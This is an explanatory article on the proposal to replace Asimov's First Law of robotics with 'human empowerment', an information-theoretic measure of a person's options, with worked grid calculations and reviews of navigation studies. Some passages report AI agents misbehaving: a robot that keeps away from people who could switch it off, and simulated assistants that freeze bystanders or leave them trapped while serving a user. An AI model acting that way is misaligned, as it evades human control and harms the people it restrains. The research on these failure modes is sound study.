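# Human empowerment as a replacement for rules against harming people in robotics

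## Asimov's First Law and human empowerment as its proposed replacement

Human empowerment measures, in bits, how much a person's actions can change what that person will sense a few moments later. A computer can calculate it from a model of the person's surroundings, without a definition of harm, health or welfare. In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (2017), Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani, computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire in England, proposed that robots should act to preserve the empowerment of people around them. They offered this as a replacement for a harm rule, which forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm. The best-known harm rule is the first of the Three Laws of Robotics, which the novelist Isaac Asimov invented for his stories.

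Forbidding harm and protecting empowerment often lead to the same conduct. A robot that knocks someone down harms them and, at least temporarily, takes away most of what they could do next. But the two approaches can differ. Locking a person in a comfortable room restricts their options without injuring them, while a shallow cut on the forearm is an injury that leaves nearly all their options in place. Whether a robot that protects people's options would also protect them from harm depends on the details of how empowerment works.

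### The Three Laws

Asimov set out his three laws of robotics in "Runaround", a 1942 short story. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, "through inaction", let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with either of the other two. The ranking is strict, so no amount of obedience or self-preservation can justify breaking the First Law. The inaction clause makes that law more demanding than a ban on injuring people, because a robot can also break it by failing to prevent harm.

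The laws malfunction in the story that introduced them. A robot named Speedy goes out to fetch selenium and ends up running in circles, because the order draws it toward the site while the danger there drives it back. According to The Conversation's *Asimov's laws of robotics aren't the moral guidelines they appear to be*, the crew break the deadlock by putting themselves in danger and telling Speedy they will die without the selenium. Roger Clarke, in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, an analysis for computing professionals, describes the laws as primarily a literary device, inconsistent and ambiguous enough to supply conflicts for many stories.

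Asimov thought the content of his laws unoriginal. In a 1981 essay, he argued that they govern the design of any tool people make, which should be safe to use, do what its user wants and not fall apart. Salge and Polani adopt this reading. They keep the aims of safety, compliance and robustness but look for a way to pursue them without relying on language.

### The case against a rule in words

Robots that share homes and workplaces with people will meet situations their designers did not foresee, so they need guidance general enough to apply there. Salge and Polani want this guidance to let a robot form new goals when circumstances call for them, give it a basis for choosing between actions that complete its task equally well, and keep it safe around people without depending on an emergency stop.

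Engineers usually prevent robots from harming people with an emergency stop, which works in a factory. A robot arm that assembles cars shuts down when a person comes near, and a motionless arm is safe. Salge explained in the Scientific American essay *Asimov's Laws Won't Stop Robots from Harming Humans* that stopping can be dangerous for other robots: a self-driving car may have to move to avoid a collision, and a care robot may have to catch an old person who is falling. An emergency stop can therefore satisfy the First Law's ban on injuring people while violating its ban on letting them come to harm through inaction.

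Salge and Polani argue against giving a robot the First Law itself partly because the robot would struggle to understand it. It would have to work out which facts in a situation are relevant to the rule, a long-standing difficulty in artificial intelligence, and connect the word "harm" to its own sensor readings, which may have little in common with human perception. They concluded that the robots of the time could not comply with an instruction such as "do no harm". The Second Law requires still more, since a robot that must obey any order must be able to interpret any order.

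Even if a robot understood language as well as a person does, people would still disagree about what harm is. Lawyers contest the word's meaning case by case, and the short sentences of the amendments to the United States constitution have led to decades of interpretation. Asimov's robots repeatedly interpret the laws in ways that satisfy the wording but defeat its purpose. A World Economic Forum article (2017) also describes harm as complex and dependent on context. It quotes Salge as saying that the team wanted behaviour "broadly in keeping with Asimov's laws" by another route.

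The argument about comprehension describes the machines of 2017, before large language models could discuss at length whether an action would hurt someone. Its strength today depends on what current robots can do with such a rule. The argument from ambiguity does not depend on the state of the technology, but it is open to a reply. A formula removes disagreement about a word only if people can choose what goes into the formula without making the same contested judgements.

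### Empowerment as channel capacity

Before empowerment was proposed as a replacement for the First Law, Alexander Klyubin, Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv had introduced it as a measure in two 2005 papers, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* and *Empowerment*. They wanted a single quantity that would be worth pursuing for any animal or artificial agent, whatever its task. For example, a bacterium with more sugar, a chimpanzee with higher rank or a person with more money could do more if it wanted to. They summed up their advice as keeping one's options open, everything else being equal.

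To capture this, we need to measure how well an agent's actions determine the outcomes it perceives. Counting actions is not enough, because several actions can lead to the same result, and one action can lead to different results on different occasions. As Klyubin and colleagues point out, an agent with a hundred possible actions that all end in the same perceived outcome has no control over anything. An agent that can reliably bring about either of two outcomes, and tell them apart, has two futures to choose from. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948 to analyse communication lines, already had a quantity for this. Klyubin and colleagues treat an agent's actions as the message going into a line and its later sensor reading as the message coming out.

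The central term is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. Written for an action A and a later sensor reading S′, it is

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A).

H stands for entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable before anyone has observed it. The mutual information is the uncertainty about the outcome minus the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. Suppose a person can leave by a left or right door and chooses each half of the time. Before the choice is known, there is one bit of uncertainty about where the person will end up. If the person always gets through the chosen door, knowing the choice removes all of that uncertainty, so the mutual information is one bit. If a slippery floor sends them through the wrong door one time in ten, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the mutual information falls to 0.53 bits. If they are equally likely to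 slide through either door whatever they choose, the mutual information is zero.

Mutual information also depends on habit. A person who always takes the left door produces an outcome that never varies, so their actions carry no information at all, although the right-hand door stands open as before. To measure what a person could do, one has to remove the effect of what they usually do. Channel capacity does this by taking the highest mutual information that any pattern of choices could achieve:

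E(r) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | r).

Here r is the situation the person is in, p(a) is a distribution giving how often they would choose each action, and E(r) is their empowerment in that situation. For the two doors on a dry floor, the maximum is one bit, which occurs when the person is equally likely to choose either door. It is still one bit for a person who has never turned right.

The person therefore need not behave according to the distribution that achieves the maximum, which is used only to calculate empowerment. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) stress in *Empowerment*, a survey of the field, that the measure depends only on how an agent could affect the world, whether or not it ever does so. The calculation also treats the actions as free interventions. It is based on what would follow if the person took each action, and ignores how their circumstances usually lead them to take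 it. This keeps mere correlation out of the result. For example, someone who opens an umbrella whenever it is about to rain has no power over the weather, even though their action predicts it very well.

In most applications, A is a sequence of actions over several steps, S′ is what the agent senses at the end, and the number of steps is called the horizon. Without noise, each sequence has exactly one result, so capacity is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the agent can tell apart. With noise, the standard method for calculating capacity is an algorithm that Suguru Arimoto and Richard Blahut published separately in 1972. It starts from an arbitrary distribution over actions and repeatedly shifts weight towards those whose outcomes differ most from the average outcome, until the capacity estimate converges.

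### A person on an open grid

Klyubin and colleagues illustrated the measure with an agent on an infinite square grid, and the same example works for a person. At each step, the person can stay put or move one cell north, south, east or west. They sense only their own position. Because there are no obstacles or randomness, their empowerment is the logarithm of the number of cells they could occupy at the end of the horizon.

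Four cells lie one step away, 8 lie two steps away, and in general 4k cells lie k steps away. Because the person can also stand still, they can reach any cell within n steps and wait there for the remaining time. Including the starting cell, the number of cells where they can end up is 1 + 4(1 + 2 + … + n), which equals 2n² + 2n + 1.

| Horizon (steps) | Possible action sequences | Reachable cells | Empowerment (bits) |
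|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 2.32 |
| 2 | 25 | 13 | 3.70 |
| 3 | 125 | 25 | 4.64 |
| 4 | 625 | 41 | 5.36 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 61 | 5.93 |

With a horizon of 4 steps, 625 different action sequences lead to only 41 cells, so the person's empowerment is 5.36 bits. Empowerment does not count action sequences because many of them end in the same cell. For example, going north and then east leads to the same place as going east and then north, and a person who senses only their position cannot tell the two apart afterwards.

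Because empowerment is defined as a maximum, a person on the open grid has the same empowerment, 5.36 bits, however they choose their moves. If they picked each step at random, with equal chances for all five moves, 61 of the 625 sequences would bring them back to where they started, and only one would take them to the cell four steps due north. The mutual information would then be 4.72 bits. To reach 5.36, they would have to favour the sequences that end in rarely visited cells until all 41 cells were equally likely. If they always walked to the same cell, the mutual information would be zero.

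Because the scale is logarithmic, equal proportional losses lower empowerment by equal amounts. Cutting the reachable cells from 40 to 20 lowers it by one bit, and so does cutting them from two to one. Losing a single cell out of 41 lowers it by less than 0.04 bits.

### From a score to a robot's choice

A robot that preserved human empowerment would use these numbers to score situations. For each available action, it would predict the resulting situation and calculate the person's empowerment there, taking an average if the action could lead to several situations. It would then take the action with the highest score. Salge and Polani also describe a more ambitious version, in which the robot scores every possible state of the world and plans a route to the best one, but they consider it infeasible in general.

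The robot carries out one action of its own. It considers the person's possible actions only to find out how much the person could do, and the person need not take any of them. Salge and Polani illustrate the difference with an agent that preserves its own empowerment near a cliff. The agent might stand where it could jump, since that gives it one more option, but it would not jump, because lying broken at the bottom would leave it with few options. When applied to people, the method does not require the robot to guess what a person wants or is about to do, but it also values every distinguishable outcome equally.

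The robot must also recognise which objects around it are human and have some account of what those people can do and perceive. It needs a forward model, which predicts what each possible action would lead to, and someone must set the horizon. Salge and Polani acknowledge that this is not a trivial problem. The forward model can be fairly simple, because it only has to relate actions to the sensor readings that follow shortly afterwards. But it must include the robot's own later movements, since the robot is part of the person's environment. If the robot cannot predict what a person's action would lead to, the calculation treats that ignorance as real randomness and underestimates the person's control.

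The choice of sensors strongly affects the result. Klyubin and colleagues put a box on the grid that the agent could push. With a horizon of 5 steps and a sensor that registered only the agent's position, empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere, the same as without the box. When the sensor also registered the box's position, empowerment near the box rose to as much as 7.79 bits, equivalent to about 221 distinguishable outcomes instead of 61. The increase came only from the agent perceiving more of the consequences of the same actions.

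Salge and Polani note that the choice of human sensors determines which capacities, and which kinds of influence on the world, a robot will protect. A robot that models a person as a position on a floor plan will protect their freedom to move about, but not their ability to see, speak or use their hands, except where these affect their movement. This strengthens the reply to the argument from ambiguity. Designers no longer have to define harm, but they must decide which human abilities matter and over what period, and people may disagree about that as readily as lawyers disagree about the meaning of "harm". The advantage of the formula is that it turns these decisions into explicit parameters, which other people can inspect and change.

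The horizon raises a similar difficulty. Salge and Polani expect a robot with a short horizon to stop a bullet or a fall into a pit, but not to recognise when a restriction now would benefit the person later. They compare the problem to environmental law, which limits what people may do today to prevent long-term damage. A longer horizon is mathematically possible, but the number of action sequences grows exponentially with it. On the grid, 4 steps give 625 sequences and 10 steps give almost ten million. Even with plenty of computing power, a long horizon can leave the measure with no basis for preferring one place to another. Salge and colleagues describe an agent in a maze of 100 cells with a horizon of 100 steps. It can get from any cell to any other in that time, so every cell receives the same score.

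### Three quantities for three laws

The 2005 papers concern an agent's influence on its own sensors. When a person and a robot are in the same room, each one's actions can affect its own sensors and the other's. Salge and Polani match three of these channels of influence to Asimov's laws, an idea they first suggested with Cornelius Glackin at a workshop in 2014.

| Quantity | Whose actions | Whose sensors | Asimov's law |
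|---|---|---|---|
| Human empowerment | The person's | The person's | First (safety) |
| Human-to-robot transfer empowerment | The person's | The robot's | Second (compliance) |
| Robot empowerment | The robot's | The robot's | Third (robustness) |

In all three cases the robot acts to keep the quantity high. For human empowerment this means staying out of people's way and removing things that limit or threaten them. Salge and Polani simulated a robot that gains by blocking a laser barrier with its body so that a person can walk past, and they cite a companion character in a computer game that kills enemies before they can shoot the player. They expect the single quantity to cover both halves of the First Law, because the person's options shrink in the same way whether the robot removes them or lets them disappear.

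Transfer empowerment is the channel capacity from one agent's actions to another agent's sensors. Salge and Polani added it because neither of the other quantities gives a robot a reason to stay near the person it serves. A robot concerned with its own empowerment may even avoid people, who are unpredictable and may be able to switch it off. If the robot also tries to maintain the person's influence on what it senses, it will stay where the person can affect it, which Salge and Polani call "operational proximity". In one of their simulations, the robot shuts down whenever the person comes within a fixed distance. Transfer empowerment is then slightly higher in a ring around the person at that distance, because the person can shut the robot down or keep it running by stepping forward or back. In another simulation, the robot copies the person's movements whenever it has a clear view of the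 person, and transfer empowerment is high wherever the robot has that view without being close enough to shut down.

Transfer empowerment from human to robot only partly resembles obedience, as the copying robot shows. The measure rewards a robot for responding consistently to a person's actions, whatever the response is. A person could learn how the robot reacts and use the reactions as a simple language of gestures. Salge and Polani admit that this is a long way from carrying out spoken orders, and they claim only to have captured certain aspects of compliance. They argue more firmly that transfer empowerment should be measured from human to robot. Measuring it from robot to human would also keep the two together, but it would reward the robot for gaining control over what the person experiences. Only one party at a time can fully control a shared feature of the environment, and they want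 the human to have that control.

Robot empowerment applies the original measure to the robot itself. A broken or trapped robot can do little, so a robot that preserves its own options will tend to avoid damage without a separate rule about self-preservation. In an experiment that Adrian Leu and colleagues reported in 2013, a physical robot followed a person around a room with obstacles while trying to maintain its own empowerment. It kept clear of the walls and did not enter a narrow passage between it and the person, because its movements there would have been too limited.

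Salge and Polani suggest that people build robots to extend their own options. They conjecture that a robot that maximised human empowerment over a long enough horizon would take the other two quantities into account without being designed to. For example, it would keep itself in working order because it could foresee that someone might need it. They have not demonstrated this, and with the short horizons that are practical today, a designer would have to include the other two quantities explicitly.

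### Fixed plans and reactive ones

All the calculations in the 2017 proposal make the simplifying assumption that the person chooses a whole sequence of actions in advance and carries it out without looking, which engineers call open-loop. Salge and Polani recognised that this was a weakness wherever two agents react to each other. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) recounts that Philippe Capdepuy had already defined a version with feedback in 2011. In *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025) developed a version in which each hypothetical action can depend on what the agent has sensed so far, along with an algorithm to compute it. Their main example is a robot on a narrow bridge in gusty wind. A robot crossing without sensing would probably fall, so the open-loop measure gives the bridge a low score and does not reflect the open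 ground on the far side. A robot that can correct its course has a better chance of getting across, and the newer measure takes this into account.

Without noise, the newer version and the simpler, open-loop one give identical results, so the figures for the open grid are the same under either. With noise, the newer version gives higher values, but not all of the increase reflects the influence of the actions. Tiomkin and colleagues point out that their formula also counts the information that intermediate observations carry about the final one. It would therefore assign some empowerment to a passenger tied to the mast of a drifting boat, because the passenger's position halfway through the trip helps predict where the trip will end. A stricter formula would leave this information out, but they do not yet have an equally convenient way to compute it. Research on the open-loop version also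 continues, and both methods that *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) uses for comparison estimate it.

### How much the authors claim

The word "replacement" in the title of the 2017 paper is stronger than any claim in the text. Salge and Polani say in their introduction that their heuristics are not a "complete and sufficient account for ethical robot behavior". They do not expect to reproduce the precise behaviour that Asimov's laws would require, and they write that human empowerment "somewhat corresponds" to the First Law. They treat safety, compliance and robustness as secondary to the robot's main task. Their evidence comes from small two-dimensional simulations, and they say that computing empowerment quickly enough and learning forward models are still problems to solve before the method could run on real robots in realistic settings. In a press release, *Empowering robots for ethical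 behavior* (2017), Salge said only that empowerment might form "an important part" of how robots behave ethically.

Salge and Polani claim that empowerment captures the intuitions that lead people to agree with the Three Laws. That is a reasonable but demanding standard, since the main intuition behind the First Law is surely that robots should not hurt people. They do intend empowerment to differ from a harm rule on one point. Salge's essay in Scientific American refers to the film *I, Robot*, in which robots confine people to minimize total harm. A robot could arrive at that policy by taking the First Law seriously, particularly the clause about allowing harm through inaction. Salge argues that a robot that preserved human empowerment would not, because confined people can no longer do most of what they otherwise could.

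## Restraint and obstruction measured as lost empowerment

Salge's argument that a robot preserving human empowerment would not confine people holds on the open grid, within limits that depend mainly on the horizon. Restraint means holding, confining or blocking a person, whether or not it injures them. People expect a harm rule to prevent injury, endangerment and restraint. Empowerment captures restraint best of the three, because restraint directly removes outcomes that a person could otherwise reach, and empowerment counts those outcomes.

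### Holding a person and locking a room

A person on the open grid has 5.36 bits of empowerment over 4 steps. If a robot grips them so firmly that they cannot leave their cell, all 625 action sequences end in the same place. With only one distinguishable outcome, their empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits, the lowest possible value. In their survey, Salge and colleagues treat zero empowerment as equivalent to the agent's death, which matters when ranking restraint against injury.

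Suppose the robot instead locks the person in a room of 3 by 3 cells. From the centre, the person can reach any of the nine cells within two steps, so their empowerment is log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits. Locking them in reduces their empowerment by 2.19 bits, less than half the loss from the grip. Most people would expect the grip to be worse, but the size of the loss depends on the horizon.

| Horizon (steps) | Open grid (bits) | Locked room, from the centre (bits) | Loss (bits) |
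|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.70 | 3.17 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 5.36 | 3.17 | 2.19 |
| 6 | 6.41 | 3.17 | 3.24 |
| 10 | 7.79 | 3.17 | 4.62 |

With a horizon of one step, the locked room doesn't reduce the empowerment of a person in the centre, because they can reach the same five cells as on the open grid (their own and the four neighbouring ones). In a corner they would lose 0.74 bits, since they could reach three cells instead of five. A person in the centre can reach every cell in the room within two steps, so longer horizons add no new cells, while the number on the open grid keeps growing.

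The measure also can't distinguish between restraints of different lengths once they last the whole horizon. If the robot's forward model predicts that the grip will end after three of the four steps, the person has one free step left and keeps 2.32 bits. But a grip that lasts four steps and one that lasts all day both score zero.

The comparison between the grip and the room also depends on how finely the person senses position. If cells were half as wide and steps half as long, 8 steps would cover the same distance as 4 did. The person could then reach 145 cells in the open and 36 in the room. The room would still remove about 2 bits of empowerment, but the grip would now remove 7.18. In a related result for robots that move in continuous space, *C-STEP* (2026) treats the effect of sensor noise as the same constant in every situation, so the noise level does not change which situation scores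 highest.

A person can have a low empowerment score without being restrained. In a corridor one cell wide, a free person can reach four cells in each direction within four steps. Counting the cell they stand on, that makes nine, the same number as in the locked room. The robot can detect restraint only by comparing situations it could bring about, such as the room with the door locked and the room with it open.

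Empowerment distinguishes between going somewhere and being taken there. A robot that straps someone into a wheelchair and pushes them around town brings them to many places, but if nothing they do affects the route, their empowerment is zero. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) makes this point against measures that consider only which states remain accessible, since those measures would not change if other agents supplied the access. The paper also compares two agents in separate locked rooms, only one of whom has a key. The one with the key has more empowerment even if they never use it, so the measure treats locking oneself in differently from depending on someone else to get out.

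### Locked houses, phones and wheelchairs

An empowerment calculation with a short horizon can miss confinement in a large house. In a house 21 cells wide and 21 deep, a person in the middle has ten clear cells in every direction. Leaving aside cases in which a locked door protects the person, a robot that locks every exit takes away their freedom to leave. But a calculation with a horizon of 10 steps or fewer would show no loss, because the person could not get outside in that many steps even if the doors were unlocked.

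A locked door lowers a person's measured empowerment only when they are near it. Suppose the doorway is one cell wide, in a wall one cell thick, and the horizon is 4 steps. When the person is four cells away, facing the door, the lock reduces their empowerment by 0.04 bits. When they are right in front of it, the reduction is 0.49 bits, because 10 of the 35 cells they could reach with the door unlocked are in the doorway or beyond it. A robot following these scores would have no reason to unlock the door while the person sat in the middle of the house, and increasing reason to do so as they walked towards it. That may be good enough if the robot can unlock the door quickly. If it has left with the key, the loss appears too late for it to act.

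Salge and Polani consider human empowerment best suited to preventing obstruction or interference that has immediate consequences. A robot blocking a doorway fits this description much better than a locked house does.

For a confiscated phone, the choice of sensors matters more than the horizon. If the robot models a person only as a position on a floor plan, taking their phone doesn't reduce their empowerment over any number of steps. The model could instead let the person spend one step making a call, and include whether they have called in what their sensors register. Over 4 steps, they could then end up in any of 41 cells without having called, or in any of 25 after calling. That makes 66 outcomes, or 6.04 bits, and taking the phone reduces this by 0.69 bits. For someone in the locked room, the phone doubles the outcomes from 9 to 18, so taking it reduces their empowerment by a full bit.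 The loss is larger when the person cannot leave, as it should be, but the calculation doesn't include the chance of rescue, because any rescuer would arrive long after the fourth step.

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) represents the choice of sensors as a matrix that selects which components of the future state count. The person's control over the phone cannot affect the result if the matrix leaves the phone out.

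Blocking a wheelchair lowers the person's measured empowerment even with a position sensor, but the size of the loss depends on the surroundings. If a robot parks in the next cell on open ground, the person can go around it and loses only 3 of 41 reachable cells, or 0.11 bits. In a corridor one cell wide, the same robot cuts the reachable cells from nine to five, a loss of 0.85 bits. If a robot moves the wheelchair out of reach of someone who cannot walk, their empowerment falls from 5.36 bits to zero, as it would under a firm grip, even though the robot never touches them.

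These figures are accurate only if the robot correctly models what the person can do. If it models everyone as able to walk, it will find no loss when it leaves a low crate across the corridor, because a walker could step over it. It will also miss most of the loss when it takes the wheelchair away.

### The laser barrier

The simulation in which a robot can clear a person's way by blocking a laser beam takes place in continuous two-dimensional space. Salge and Polani calculated the person's empowerment for each position the robot could occupy and mapped the results. Values are highest near the right-hand wall, where the robot would block the beam and open up the space beyond it. They are low right beside the person, where the robot would be in the way. Farther away, the values are all the same because the robot's exact position doesn't affect what the person can do within the horizon.

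The advantage of blocking the beam is large only when the person is close to it, for the same reason that a locked door lowers measured empowerment only when someone is near. The flat part of the map may also pose a practical difficulty, because a robot that compares only the results of its next action would find no difference in score there. It would need to plan further ahead for the scores to direct it towards the beam.

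In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World*, Salge described the beam as "harmful for the human, but not harmful for the robot". In the published simulation, however, the beam stops the person as a wall would. The person senses only their own position, and nothing in the model represents a burn. If the beam burned people but let them pass, it would remove none of their reachable positions, and the robot would gain nothing by blocking it. The simulation therefore supports the claim that the robot would clear an obstruction, but it does not test whether the robot would protect someone from injury.

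### Training a robot to stay out of the way

In *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, van der Heiden, Mirus and van Hoof (2020) used human empowerment to train a simulated robot through reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. The robot had to cross a space shared with five simulated people, who followed ORCA, an algorithm in which everyone does their share to avoid collisions.

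Van der Heiden and colleagues estimated how much each person's choice of velocity affected a map of nearby occupants and their movements one step later. This one-step estimate would not capture the effect of the locked room. But the robot learned to maximise its total reward over a trip, with later rewards counting for less, so it could still learn to avoid getting in someone's way several steps later.

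They compared it with ORCA and three learned methods in 500 test scenarios. They then looked more closely at SARL, the strongest learned method, and at a robot that the simulated people could not see. Since people did not react to the invisible robot, their travel time in that case is how long the trip takes without disturbance.

| Robot | People's travel time (s) | Robot's travel time (s) | Separation (m) | Jerk (m/s³) | Collision rate |
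|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with human empowerment | 9.1 | 10.9 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.001 |
| SARL | 10.7 | 10.6 | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.002 |
| Invisible to people | 9.1 | 11.5 | 0.85 | 0.73 | – |

The clearest result, in the first column, is that people took 1.6 seconds longer to reach their goals around SARL than around the invisible robot, but no longer around the robot trained with empowerment. That robot took only 0.3 seconds more than SARL to reach its own goal. In one example, it waited for three people whom SARL had overtaken or forced to change course. It also moved more smoothly, with lower jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). Both robots kept almost the same average distance from people, so the one trained with empowerment stayed out of people's way without keeping much farther from them.

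Thirty volunteers then each steered one of the simulated people and rated the robots' social performance from 1 to 10. They gave the empowerment-trained robot the highest scores.

The collision figures give much weaker evidence. The difference between 0.001 and 0.002 amounts to less than one collision in 500 scenarios, and ORCA had none at all. More importantly, van der Heiden and colleagues kept a collision penalty in the reward:

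reward = 0.75 × (estimated human empowerment) + 0.25 × (navigation reward).

The navigation reward was 1 for reaching the goal and −0.25 for a collision, with a smaller penalty for coming within 0.2 metres of someone. These values are hard-coded, although the researchers write in their conclusion that their approach "avoids the hard-coded reward signals". They describe the weighting of empowerment against this reward as a trade-off between social compliance, which empowerment promotes, and safety. Empowerment therefore supplemented the harm rule in this experiment rather than replacing it. The researchers did not test empowerment without the collision penalty, so the experiment does not show whether the robot would still avoid hitting people.

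### Empowerment as a measure of navigation

*In Search of a Lost Metric* (Baddam, Chalaki and colleagues, 2025) used human empowerment to evaluate robots that others had designed or trained without it. Empowerment was not part of any robot's reward, so the study did not test whether it could replace a collision penalty. The simulated robot and people started around a circle and crossed to the opposite side, with the people again following ORCA. The robot used ORCA, SARL, another learned method called SAC, or a method that drove straight ahead at constant speed, with 500 trials of each.

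People's empowerment fell as they converged on the centre, recovered as they separated, and was lower in larger crowds. A conventional discomfort measure, which registers only whether someone has come too close, stayed at zero until the closest encounters and then jumped. Empowerment began to decline before then, so it could serve as an earlier and more gradual sign of obstruction. The distributions of average empowerment differed significantly between methods (Kruskal–Wallis statistic 1233.4). SAC and the straight-line robot each differed from all the others.

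This does not make average empowerment a measure of safety. SAC reached its goal in 99% of trials, ORCA in 45.6%, SARL in 44% and the straight-line robot in 5%. The other trials ended in timeouts or collisions. Because a collision ended the trial, the average left out any empowerment a real person would have lost afterwards. Baddam and colleagues acknowledge that methods with low success rates can score higher on empowerment for this reason. They recommend using empowerment alongside existing measures, and leave to future work its use in robot design and studies of how real people perceive the robots.

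Two navigation papers from 2026 take other approaches. *C-STEP* adds the robot's own empowerment, rather than that of the people around it, to the reward as a safety measure. *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* uses proxemics, the study of the distances people keep from one another, and retains a penalty for collisions. It reports collision rate, minimum distance and the share of time the robot spends inside someone's personal space. It calculates the social measures only for successful trips so that collisions do not distort them.

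### Restraining one person to help another

Baddam and colleagues' averages include the effect of people crowding one another. To isolate an assistant's effect, Yang and colleagues compared a person's empowerment around a trained assistant with that person's empowerment around one that acted at random. Their simulations used 5-by-5 grids with boxes and walls, and a horizon of 3 steps. The assistant served one person, the user, while a bystander pursued their own goals. Yang and colleagues measured empowerment as the mutual information for a particular pattern of behaviour, not the maximum over all patterns, so their values are not directly comparable with those in the grid example.

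Researchers generated 100 layouts for each of four levels of capability and trained assistants either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help them reach it. Depending on capability and objective, the assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of layouts. Any reduction counted, however small, so these figures don't measure how serious the reductions were.

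Some assistants reduced the bystander's empowerment by getting in the way, for example by stopping on the bystander's goal or standing in a narrow gap between boxes. In another layout, the bystander began trapped in a corner behind a box. The assistant could have moved the box at any time but left it there because moving it would not have helped the user. Asimov's inaction clause would cover that case, but a robot designed to consider only its user's empowerment has no reason to intervene.

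The most capable assistant could also freeze the bystander for three steps. Empowerment was calculated over a three-step horizon, so a bystander at the start of a freeze has zero empowerment, like the person in the robot's grip. Assistants that inferred the user's goal reduced the bystander's empowerment in 96% of these layouts, compared with 27% for assistants that maximised the user's empowerment. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistants treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to remove it. The empowerment-maximising assistants assumed that the bystander would move at random when they calculated the user's empowerment, so they had already allowed for those movements and gained less by stopping them.

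An obvious remedy is to include the bystander's empowerment in the objective. In an experiment with 110 layouts, an assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's in 106. When the assistant maximised the sum of the two, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of those 106 layouts and did not change significantly in the rest. The user achieved fewer goals as a result. Yang and colleagues gave both people equal weight but had no independent basis for deciding whose options should come first. With more bystanders, the assistant would also need to know what each of them could do.

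## Injury measured as lost empowerment

A robot that grips someone's arm directly takes away outcomes they could otherwise reach, while breaking the arm does so only if the person needed it to reach them. In an essay for The Conversation, Salge wrote that restraining people would reduce their empowerment in the short term, and that "significantly hurting them could remove their empowerment altogether". Death reduces empowerment to zero, since a dead person can no longer affect anything. But most injuries are far less severe, and a sprain or a burn may lower the score a little or leave it unchanged.

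How much empowerment a person loses depends on what the injury does to the channel between their actions and their senses. An injury can remove actions, slow them down, make their results unreliable, or dull the senses that register those results.

### Lost actions and slower ones

Confiscating a phone reduces the empowerment of a person on the open grid by 0.69 bits over 4 steps. If a robot instead crushes the hand they dial with, the loss is the same, because the calculation has no term for the hand itself. If they can dial with either hand, crushing one does not reduce their empowerment. People have two hands, two eyes and two ears, so a robot with a simple model of what people do could miss a serious injury to any one of these.

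A leg injury usually slows a person down without removing any direction of movement. Suppose an injured person can move only on every second time step. Over 4 time steps they get two moves, so they can reach 13 cells instead of the 41 a healthy person can reach. Their empowerment is log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits, a loss of 1.66 bits.

| Horizon (steps) | Cells within reach, healthy | Cells within reach, injured | Loss (bits) |
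|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 | 5 | 1.38 |
| 4 | 41 | 13 | 1.66 |
| 10 | 221 | 61 | 1.86 |
| 20 | 841 | 221 | 1.93 |

As the horizon grows, the loss from the leg injury approaches 2 bits but stays below it, because a person who can go half as far in every direction can reach about a quarter of the area. The loss from the locked room keeps growing without limit. The leg injury reduces empowerment more than the locked room does at a horizon of 2 steps (1.38 bits against 0.53), but less at a horizon of 4 steps (1.66 against 2.19).

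A slow leg also doesn't reduce empowerment in a small enough space. Two moves are enough to reach any of the nine cells from the centre of the locked room, so a robot that lamed someone it had already locked in would not further reduce their empowerment over 4 steps. The score also doesn't depend on how long the leg will take to heal. A sprain that lasts a week and a permanent disability that slows the person equally both reduce empowerment by 1.66 bits.

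### Unreliable hands and dulled senses

Some injuries leave every action available but make the results less certain. Suppose a person has to press one of two buttons, and a tremor makes them hit the wrong one 10% of the time. The tremor cuts their empowerment from 1 bit to 0.53 bits.

These figures are the same as those for the slippery floor in front of two doors, so the calculation doesn't distinguish a fault in the floor from a fault in the person's nerves. Guckelsberger and Salge acknowledge in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?* that the measure doesn't separate damage to an agent from disorder in its surroundings. They consider this a strength, because the theories of cognition they draw on treat body and surroundings as inseparable. It is less desirable in a replacement for the First Law, since most people would want a robot to treat a damaged nervous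 system as more serious than a slippery floor.

Even rare slips reduce empowerment disproportionately. One slip in a hundred reduces it by 0.08 bits, and one in ten by 0.47 bits, nearly half the value of the choice. At one in two, the choice has no influence on the result. A condition that reversed every choice would not reduce empowerment, because the person could always get one button by aiming for the other.

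The figure of 0.53 bits also assumes that the person cannot correct a slip. Suppose they can see which button they hit and have time to press again, and only the last press counts. Both presses would go wrong one time in a hundred, so a calculation that allowed for the correction would give 0.92 bits. The open-loop calculations in the 2017 proposal would still give 0.53 because they fix both presses in advance. They therefore overstate the effect of a tremor on anyone who can see and correct a slip.

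Dulled senses lower empowerment even if the person can move as well as before. Suppose a blow to the head blurs someone's sight so that they can tell only which 3 by 3 block of cells they are in. If they start in the middle of a block, the 41 cells they can walk to fall into nine blocks. Their empowerment drops to log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits, the same as in the locked room.

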